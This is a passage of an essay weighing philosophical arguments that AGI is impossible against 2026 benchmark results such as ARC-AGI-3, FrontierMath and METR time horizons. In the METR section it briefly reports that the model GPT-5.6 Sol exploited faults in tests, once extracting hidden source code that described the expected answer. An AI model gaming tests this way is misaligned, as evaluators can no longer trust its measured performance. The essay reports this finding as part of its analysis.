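lim(T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀^T X(t) dt = E[X].

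The left side is the average along a single history, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Per round, that is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949, or a loss of about 5%. The table shows what happens to players who start with $100.

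| Rounds | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of a player who wins half her rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players have more than they started with. The average is high because a few extremely lucky players become very rich, so someone who planned her finances around it would probably go broke.

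Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself until its average error on n training examples is small. That error is

R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the program's answer f(x) is from the correct answer y. Its designers want the error to stay small on new cases, but the standard theory promises this only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases from a different distribution. If so, a program's good test results don't guarantee that it will do well later.

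### Does a changing world defeat learning?

The gamble is non-ergodic but very easy to model. A program that watched one player for a few hundred rounds could learn the two factors and estimate how often each occurs. Her wealth may keep reaching levels the program has never seen, but the rule for moving from one level to the next stays the same. The program could even learn to play well if players were allowed to stake just part of their money. When a player stakes a quarter of her wealth, a win makes her 12.5% richer and a loss makes her 10% poorer, so one of each leaves her 1.25% better off.

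Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But this means non-ergodicity matters much less to their argument than it first appears. Their argument depends more on whether human behaviour and its surroundings contain patterns stable enough to learn, and we can't settle that from the definition of ergodicity. Many such patterns seem to exist. For example, most long sentences in a conversation are new, but they consist of familiar words in a familiar grammar.

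The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a learner will fail. A doctor who trained before 2020 had never seen a case of COVID-19, but much of what she knew about viruses and lungs still applied. Everything in her brain came from the past, through either her own experience or evolution. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people respond well to new situations, so a system formed entirely by the past can act well in a changing world. They need a further reason to think that only a living system could do this.

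Simon presents a similar objection as a dilemma. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion and "muddle through". If coping with the world means acting as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the stock market and elections, then people don't cope. If it means getting by with rough rules, computers can do that too. Landgrebe and Smith replied that the argument Simon attacked was his own reconstruction, not theirs. Even so, his dilemma is a problem for anyone who argues that the world's unpredictability limits machines but not people.

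Even if the brain is too complex to model, a machine can match an ability without copying the organ that produces it. Simon compares AI with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that couldn't reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. Musicians still made real music with it. Similarly, a program might be unable to predict what a particular person will say next and still say something just as sensible.

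### Impossible, or impossible so far?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches, accepts much of the book's description of complex systems but not its conclusion. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) argues that the book shows at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics. He distinguishes the claim that no known method can model complex systems from the claim that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, stronger claim and give the halting problem as an example of what they mean by mathematical impossibility. But the halting problem is proved unsolvable by contradiction, and they offer no comparable proof for AGI. Instead, they examine the available kinds of model and argue that each one fails.

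Landgrebe and Smith do consider future mathematics, but they write that the necessary advance would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as leading scientists who have ruled it out. Rapaport regards this as an appeal to authority and points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

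Rapaport also rejects the premise that building AGI requires emulating the human brain and mind in software. In his terms, a program *emulates* a person if it produces the same behaviour in the same way, and *simulates* her if it produces the same behaviour by any method. He argues that AGI needs only simulation, and because human ability varies, a machine only has to perform within the human range. He applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars, for which the book demands the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers have no such proof, so he thinks the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total.

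Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument had never required a perfect emulation. They think people can't model the brain well enough at any level of precision, because human mathematics can describe regular patterns but not irregular ones. In October 2026 they repeated that the human mind can't create mathematics that captures a complex system as a whole, even with learning algorithms.

They are right that they don't demand perfection. Simon quotes the book's definition, under which a model is "adequate" if it meets the requirements it was built for, even if it makes errors that don't affect those requirements. But this makes their conclusion harder to prove, because they have to show that every imperfect model would fall short of human-level performance. They accept that language models are partial models of a complex system and get syntax mostly right, but they give no theorem on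 how good a partial model can become.

Turbulence, the chaotic motion of a fluid, is one of the book's examples of something that nobody can model exactly. Rapaport asked what it had to do with cognition, and Landgrebe and Smith replied that the blood vessels supplying the brain's neurons are full of turbulence. That may make an exact model of a brain impossible, but a machine without blood vessels doesn't need a model of blood flow. Engineers also build aircraft that fly safely through turbulent air, although they can't predict the path of every eddy.

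One of the book's more specific claims was at least much too strong as a prediction about performance. Rapaport quotes a passage saying that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT later in the year the book came out. Rapaport thinks ChatGPT arguably does give such responses, though he doesn't think it understands them. Landgrebe and Smith still deny that chatbots hold conversations in the full human sense.

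Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines can't be made to respond well, without preparation, to situations unlike any before. They suggest testing this with constantly renewed data that developers can't use for training, and they predict that machines will fail because they can't handle word sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, the claim about word sequences is already false, since chatbots regularly answer questions that nobody has written in the same words before. A fairer test would keep introducing new kinds of task. If a machine kept up with people on them, that would be strong evidence against the thesis.

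### Dreyfus on skill and background

Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research grew into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people usually act by seeing at once what matters in a situation, not by applying rules to facts. They can do this because they have a background of bodily skills, habits and shared customs that they could never fully spell out. If a programmer tried to replace this background with rules for deciding what is relevant, the program would need further rules for deciding when those rules applied, and so on without end.

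AI researchers soon ran into this problem. Roger Schank wrote "scripts" for standard situations such as eating in a restaurant, and Marvin Minsky proposed "frames", with a birthday party as his example. *Speaking the language of the computer* explains that a program couldn't determine which script or frame applied to a real situation. To choose, it seemed to need a larger frame containing all the contexts of everyday life. If a diner collapses, for instance, the restaurant script is useless, and nobody can write a rule for every such interruption.

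Dreyfus's prediction that hand-written rules would not produce common sense has held up well. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give computers the everyday facts that people take for granted, and after 40 years it had collected 25 million of them. *Can Machines Be in Language?*, a column in Communications of the ACM, notes that even this collection didn't give expert systems (programs that imitate specialists) enough common sense to be experts.

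Dreyfus's doubts about what digital computers could achieve have held up much less well. He thought that strong chess players notice the promising part of the board before they calculate, and that programs that only calculated would not get far. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by calculating. Current language models also use context to interpret ambiguous sentences, which Dreyfus thought a machine could not do without something like our own background.

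In 1980 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five levels of skill, from the beginner, who follows explicit rules, to the expert, who acts without them. They argued that machines can't become experts, because experts don't rely on rules and machines have no biological bodies. AlphaZero is a counterexample to the argument about rules. It became an expert at chess without being given any rules for playing well. Its computer does follow rules for multiplying numbers, but these are no more rules about good chess than the chemical laws that govern a grandmaster's neurons.

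Dreyfus's argument is still a challenge in everyday settings, which have no fixed board or score and where almost anything may turn out to matter. A machine that could handle surprises in a busy household or hospital ward as well as an experienced person would refute him there too.

### Denning on knowledge that nobody can write down

The computer scientist Peter Denning makes a related argument in his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*. It is about tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, an announcement by his publisher, gives the five kinds that he believes machine learning can't capture:

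- common sense
- our daily dealings with other people and our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills
- social and historical culture.

Denning calls the obstacle "the representation problem". A computer can process something only if it exists in a physical form that the machine can recognise, and he argues that tacit knowledge is hard to put into such a form. A great violinist, for example, can't tell a student how to produce the music she plays.

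But people can record the results of a skill even if they can't describe it. Microphones can capture the violinist's sound, and cameras and sensors can capture her arm movements and bow pressure. A learning program needs examples of the performance, not an explanation. Similarly, English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", though few can state the rule. A language model learns the order from ordinary text, most of which never mentions the rule.

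Denning argues in an earlier column in Communications of the ACM that statistical inference from recorded data is unlikely to reveal tacit knowledge, because nobody can record such knowledge. The example of word order shows that this doesn't follow, since people's behaviour can contain evidence of knowledge they can't state. Denning also expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge that humans can't understand. If he is right, being impossible to put into words doesn't by itself keep knowledge out of a machine.

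A shortage of data is a more serious obstacle. The internet contains a lot of text but very few records of how hard a surgeon pulls on a thread. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, which they describe as working below the level of consciousness. "Ever" seems too strong, because a machine can produce some of the data itself. Engineers have taught walking robots to keep their balance by letting a neural network practise in a simulator, without writing down how to balance. Cooking a meal or bathing a patient is much harder to simulate. That difficulty is a good reason to expect some physical skills to arrive late or be expensive, but it doesn't show that machines can't acquire them.

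It is also unclear how much a machine needs a human body to learn what people learn through theirs. An obstetrician who has never given birth can still become excellent at her job by learning from patients, colleagues and practice. But she has a human body and knows what pain is like, and nobody has shown how much of her skill depends on that.

Physical skills matter little under the definitions of AGI used by Hendrycks and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute, but AI Impacts' definition of full automation of labour includes physical jobs like nursing and plumbing. Someone persuaded by Denning's violinist example should therefore lower their probability of full automation more than their probability of AGI. Denning's points about common sense and culture matter under all three definitions.

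The claim about performance would be wrong if a machine reached expert level in a skill that experts can't describe. Trained listeners could test this for the violin by comparing recordings without knowing which player was human. Denning also says that a robot can't grasp how the musician feels, and the column says that machines can't care about anything or make commitments. It points out that when a language model causes damage, we hold its designers responsible. Someone could accept these points about feeling, care and responsibility and still expect a machine to do the work that a person had promised to do.

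### Finding new uses for things

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman conclude from biology that true AGI is not achievable within the present algorithmic framework of AI research. Their argument rests on affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer to a particular creature. A person can sit on a chair, for example, while a cat may use it as a hiding place. They argue that nobody can list in advance all the uses of an object, even one as simple as a screwdriver. In their view, an algorithm can work only with possibilities somebody has defined beforehand, so only organisms can discover and exploit new affordances.

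They are probably right that no complete list of uses exists. But a program doesn't need such a list to find a use. If it can represent the shape and stiffness of objects and predict what happens when they push against each other, it can work out that a screwdriver will lift the lid off a paint tin. A finite program can generate an unlimited number of such ideas, just as a finite grammar can generate an unlimited number of sentences. (Schlereth's argument that a computer can't invent new concepts with a finite set of symbols has the same weakness.)

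An experiment OpenAI published in 2019 shows this on a small scale. Simulated players practised hide-and-seek in a world of boxes, walls and ramps. The seekers learned to get over the hiders' walls by climbing a ramp onto a box and moving the box while standing on it. The researchers hadn't planned for this use of a box. But the players had a fixed set of possible actions and needed millions of games, so what they did is far from how a person improvises in an unfamiliar kitchen.

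A defender could reply that the designers still chose what the program can represent. A program that represents only shape and stiffness will never discover a use that depends on magnetism. This limits simple programs, but better sensors and learning methods can expand what programs can represent. Human senses have limits too, and we discovered magnetism by noticing its effects on things we could see, without feeling it directly.

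Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also connect the search for new uses to the goals that organisms have because they must keep themselves alive. Even if machines never have such goals, people can give them others. Suppose someone asked a robot to repair a leak in a workshop it had never seen. If it found new uses for the objects there as readily as a person would, that would count heavily against the argument. Researchers would have to check that those uses weren't in the robot's training data, which would be difficult if it had learned from most of the internet.

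### Arguments about understanding and experience

Other critics argue that machines will lack an inner life, whatever they can do. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back symbols that they read as good answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what this man does, so running a program isn't enough for understanding.

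A common reply is that the man, the rulebook and the room together understand Chinese, even if the man alone doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand a word. The room gives the same answers whichever side is right. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) associates Searle's argument with the view that a language model can pass the Turing test without being intelligent. Searle accepted that some machines can think, because he regarded our bodies, including our brains, as machines.

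A recent argument about consciousness comes from Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, although PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he isn't speaking for the company. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation is a way of describing physical processes, not something that exists in them independently. The steps are roughly these:

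1. The voltages inside a chip vary continuously.
2. They count as ones and zeros only because someone has decided which voltages stand for which symbol.
3. Only a being that already has experiences can make such a decision.
4. Computation therefore depends on conscious beings, so it can't be what produces consciousness.

Lerchner adds that a chip can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose. He thinks simulating a brain likewise wouldn't produce experiences. *Computation enables action*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea that machine consciousness is impossible, arguing that there is nothing magical about biological brains.

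The comparison with glucose doesn't work for every process. A simulated calculator gives real answers, even though a simulated plant makes no sugar. Rapaport similarly writes that an emulation of an information-based process, such as cognition, can be the real thing. Experience may be like glucose while proving a theorem is like adding numbers, in which case a machine could prove theorems as well as we do without feeling anything. Lerchner doesn't object to this, and recommends treating AGI as a "powerful, but inherently non-sentient tool".

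Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines can't have a will also doesn't rule out human-level performance. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) reports their view that every AI application depends on human intentions. Even if they are right, a system that did whatever people asked, as well as any person could, would be an AGI under every definition based on performance.

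These arguments count against AGI only if some human ability requires understanding, experience or a will. Comforting a bereaved friend might be such an ability, if doing it well requires having felt grief. People could test this by comparing how much a machine and a human helped. If the machine helped just as much, it would have matched the ability, whether or not it felt anything.

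## What do the results of current AI systems show about possibility?

A single machine that does a task disproves the claim that no machine can do it. Proving that a machine has reached AGI is much harder. A system could pass a thousand tests and fail the next one, so no list of successes proves that it is general. A failure is even weaker evidence about what is possible, since the next system may have a different design, training or tools.

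A success also doesn't count if the answers had leaked into the training data, or if the test was easier than the task the critics had in mind. Many of the disputes over the 2026 results are about one of these two problems.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions, so they have to try actions, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, tried the games before the launch. People can solve all of the games. The test measures both whether a player finishes and how many actions she needs. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

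Every leading AI system scored below 1% when the benchmark launched, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). The table shows how quickly the best scores rose.

| Month (2026) | Model | Company | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
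| July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% |

These scores come from the foundation's "Standard harness". A harness is the software that passes information to a model and manages its memory. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model saves. Another, the "Provider Adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between the two models' scores on the standard harness, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

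The right number for measuring progress from one model to the next is 62.7%, but 99.9% counts just as much for judging whether a machine can play these games, because memory software is part of the machine. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company gave Sol the same kind of memory in July. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. The earlier failure was therefore not a limit of the model.

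By 20 November, ARC Prize listed scores above 97% for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so the later scores probably come from the adapter too, and they shouldn't be compared with 62.7%.

The games bear most directly on the claim that machines can't cope with situations they haven't prepared for. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although the foundation had expected machines to need far more trial and error than people. Astra also developed its own shorthand for objects, positions and plans, which is a small counterexample to Schlereth's claim that a computer can't go beyond its given symbols. However, naming the parts of a game is far simpler than discovering relativity. The foundation stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

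### Mathematics with and without known answers

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. OpenAI rounds this to 98%.

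The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI also paid for the original benchmark and has had access to many of its problems. Neither the changes to the test nor OpenAI's involvement comes close to explaining a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but both are reasons to look for evidence from problems whose answers nobody knew.

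OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. According to the conjecture, any network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a collection of closed loops such that every link lies on exactly two of them. If the proof is right, Sol can't have copied it from its training data, because no proof existed before.

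A bigger claim followed in November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude and written in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. Anyone can run the software, so checking should be fairly easy, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relies on no unproved assumption.

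A company may publish one proof without mentioning a hundred failed attempts. The omission matters a great deal for judging how reliable a system is, but one correct proof is enough to show that a machine can prove a theorem that had defeated people. It would also refute the popular claim that language models can only repeat what people have already written, though not Lucas's argument. Lucas accepted that a machine might do any particular thing a mathematician does and denied only that one machine could do all of them.

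### How long a task can a machine finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives models many tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to their successes and failures. In simplified form, the probability that a model completes a task of length t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete 80% of tasks that take a person four hours.

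METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It gave only a lower bound because it considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them, and it was running out of those.

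Cheating makes the measurement even less reliable. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

Even the lower bound is evidence against an argument that computer scientist Yann LeCun made in 2023. LeCun reasoned that if each token a language model writes has a probability e of being a fatal mistake, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1% and n at 10,000, that is about 0.005%. Models now complete tasks that require far more than 10,000 tokens, which they couldn't do if small mistakes were usually fatal. They can run their code, detect failures and fix them. LeCun was criticising a type of model,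 though, and has never argued that AGI is impossible.

### Research that needs judgement

On 20 November, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

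In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is the way companies train models. In coding and mathematics, a computer can check millions of attempts and reward the right ones. Nobody can do this for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

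Models show a similar weakness in professional work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models on long tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model completed 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, reports that each task had an eight-hour limit and that every model scored zero in law. Some failures came from safety filters, which companies install deliberately. Showing that people do better would require scores from human professionals on the same tasks under the same time limit.

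The evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than METR's figures suggest, and that the gap is growing. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a METR investigation in November found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. These findings are compatible, because a tool can double a team's speed without being able to do the team's work alone.

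These failures fit equally well with the view that judgement depends on something computers can't have and the view that companies haven't yet found a good way to train it, so they don't show that judgement is beyond machines. To tell the two apart, we would have to see whether the gap closes as training methods improve, and the record is still too short for that.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

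Landgrebe and Smith reject inferring general ability from such scores. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

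These two problems distort the scores in opposite directions. Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but many of the flawed tests rejected working code, which makes it look worse. The 59.4% is 82 of the 138 problems audited, and the whole test has 500. If none of the 82 accepted a correct solution, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%. The best reported scores were about 80%. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a strong model kept failing them, so they were also the most likely to be faulty. The audit is therefore good evidence against relying on this test, but the 59.4% is not evidence that models are worse at programming than their scores suggest.

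Landgrebe and Smith have better evidence on contamination. In one study they cite, some commercial models could guess wrong options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. Leading models scored about 23% on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, when it used private code, compared with more than 70% for similar models on the older test, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were also longer and harder. More generally, they appeal to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

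Their objection is much weaker against the other results of 2026. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for its official scores, and a model has to discover the rules of each by playing. Some information about the games could still leak, because ARC Prize has to test models that the companies host. Companies can also train on public games of the same kind, which is the sort of optimisation Goodhart's law describes. But a person who gets better at unfamiliar games by playing many others has learned something general, and the same seems true of a machine.

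The objection is weakest against a new proof, because mathematicians can check it line by line without trusting any benchmark. But the most impressive proofs are still the companies' own claims. ARC Prize ran its own tests, so its results are the best independent evidence here. METR's evaluations are only partly independent, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post on Sol, and METR (2026) let Anthropic review and edit its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 before signing off on the final text.

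### Has AGI already arrived?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more guarded, telling reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman said that the arrival of AGI was no longer a contractual trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

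Both men had been more specific earlier in the year. R&D World reports that Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, by which he meant an AI agent that could create an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon faded. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia. Brockman thought AI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, which he expected to be able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven.

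ARC Prize has a stricter standard, defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. After Astra achieved such a score, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop still wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". That is reasonable, since mastering a few kinds of game doesn't show that a system can acquire every human skill.

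OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. An EconoTimes article on Astra's game scores (2026) points out that the scores don't show whether Astra meets that standard. OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. In the tests by Kan and colleagues, Astra completed 9.6% of the tasks.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "AGI" means. Huang and Knoop could both accept every result in this section, and Huang could still say that AGI exists while Knoop said that nobody has shown that it does. Some people want a standard that even humans would fail. Entrepreneur quotes the view that we will have AGI when we can trust the output without checking it, but hospitals and newspapers check the work of very capable people.

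Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, called large language models "deeply flawed imitators" in an October 2025 lecture. He argued that they often fail outside the kinds of examples they were trained on, and his example was image systems that couldn't label the parts of an elephant. He also argued that the benefits of scale were fading, and cited GPT-5 as a disappointment. The results of 2026 count against his claim about scale, at least in games, mathematics and coding. His complaint about unevenness has held up better. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's November model solves extremely hard problems but has just as much trouble working out what the user wanted.

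Marcus recommends combining neural networks with other methods and doubts that AGI is the right goal for now. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* discusses an interview in which Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI. Neither man's view implies that AGI is impossible, and both could be right about language models even if AGI is built in their lifetimes.

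### Which impossibility arguments predict a failure?

We can test an argument that AGI is impossible against results like these only if it implies that machines will fail at something we can observe. The arguments differ greatly in this respect.

| Argument | Predicted failure | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | Responding well to new situations without preparation | New kinds of task, constantly renewed |
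| Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues | Behaving like people in complex situations | Compare a machine's behaviour with people's across a random sample of situations |
| Schlereth | Inventing a new concept | Train a model only on texts from before 1905 and see whether it arrives at relativity |
| Denning | Expert skills that nobody can put into words | Blind comparison with human experts |
| Lucas and Penrose | No particular task that people can do | None with a finite number of questions |
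| Searle and Lerchner | None in performance | None based on performance |

Even a machine that passed every benchmark would not affect the arguments of Lucas, Penrose, Searle and Lerchner, so neither side should cite benchmark results in disputes about them.

Landgrebe and Smith make the clearest prediction about performance, and ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to the test they propose. They could reply that its games are too orderly to resemble real life, and ARC Prize would accept that. But another part of their paper makes the prediction hard to test at all. They are confident that no one can design evaluations that detect reliable performance in a changing world without becoming "targets of optimization". If they are right, they could dismiss any success as the product of optimisation and still count any failure in their favour.

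They could avoid this by naming in advance a set of tasks, a level of human performance and a rule about what developers may train on, and by agreeing that they would be wrong if a machine reached that level. Lijo did something similar for his more modest thesis when he listed the results that would count against it.

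## How much confidence should a claim of impossibility get?

A reader who has found a fault in every argument that AGI is impossible may have missed something, and so may a reader who finds one of them convincing. Both need a way to turn their opinion of an argument into a probability. Past examples show what a good claim of impossibility looks like, but not how often such claims are right.

### Three claims that failed

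In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we would never know the chemical composition of the stars. He reasoned that we can study stars only by looking at them (American Institute of Physics, *Comte's Bad Prediction*). That was true at the time, but starlight contains more information than Comte realised. Each chemical element absorbs light of particular colours, which leaves dark lines in a star's spectrum, and astronomers can identify the elements by matching these lines with ones they produce in a laboratory.

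The first clues were already in print when Comte made his claim. Hearnshaw (2010) points out in *Auguste Comte's Blunder* that Joseph Fraunhofer had studied the lines in the spectra of the Sun and a few bright stars by 1823, but Comte had evidently not read his papers. In 1859, 24 years after Comte's claim, Gustav Kirchhoff deduced that the Sun contains sodium. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of about 50 stars and reported nine elements in one, Aldebaran, though they were wrong about four. Astronomers needed quantum theory and most of another century to measure how much of each element a star contains. Comte had also said that the temperatures of the stars would always be hidden, but two astronomers in Potsdam published the first attempts to measure them in 1909.

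The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a similar mistake about flight. Today in Science History dates his article "The Outlook for the Flying Machine" to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. In an essay in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he based his main argument on geometry. If we multiply every length in a machine by L, its weight grows by L³ but the area of its wings grows only by L², so

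lift / weight ∝ 1/L.

Doubling a machine's size halves its lift relative to its weight. Newcomb thought that a machine small enough to fit in a watch case might carry a button across a room, but he doubted that any larger version could carry a man.

The law is correct, but it applies only to machines of the same design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that engineers could change the design as they made the machine bigger, and Newcomb agreed. He still concluded that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and he thought this was as fully demonstrated as "any physical fact". In 1905 the Wrights flew 24 miles with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. Newcomb had also asked how a pilot could stop, since the machine would fall once it slowed down. Pilots solved this by landing while still moving fast.

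Ernest Rutherford's remark about atomic energy is harder to call a mistake. In September 1933 he told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes him more fully as saying that a single reaction might release much more energy than the incoming particle supplied, but that on average this was "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". Physicists were then firing charged particles at atoms, and nearly all the particles missed the nucleus.

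The post calls the remark perfectly reasonable in context, which seems right for the method Rutherford was discussing. But another method, using neutrons, was already foreseeable. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report of the meeting in the journal *Nature*, repeats the warning about moonshine but also predicts that the neutron will be "a very powerful weapon of research". Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, more neutrons fly out and can split other nuclei. Physicists discovered this splitting in 1938 and ran the first reactor in 1942.

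### Two claims that stood

A perpetual motion machine would do work forever without a supply of energy. Inventors have proposed such machines for centuries, and none has worked. Under the law of conservation of energy, nobody can create energy, only change its form. Physicists have tested this law in many kinds of experiments, and it applies to every machine, whatever its parts. A physicist can therefore reject a new perpetual motion machine without finding the fault in its design.

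Radium seemed at first to contradict the law of conservation of energy, because a speck of it gives off heat year after year. Newcomb wrote that it embodied "perpetual motion itself, almost". The heat turned out to come from energy stored in the nuclei of radium atoms, which is consistent with the law.

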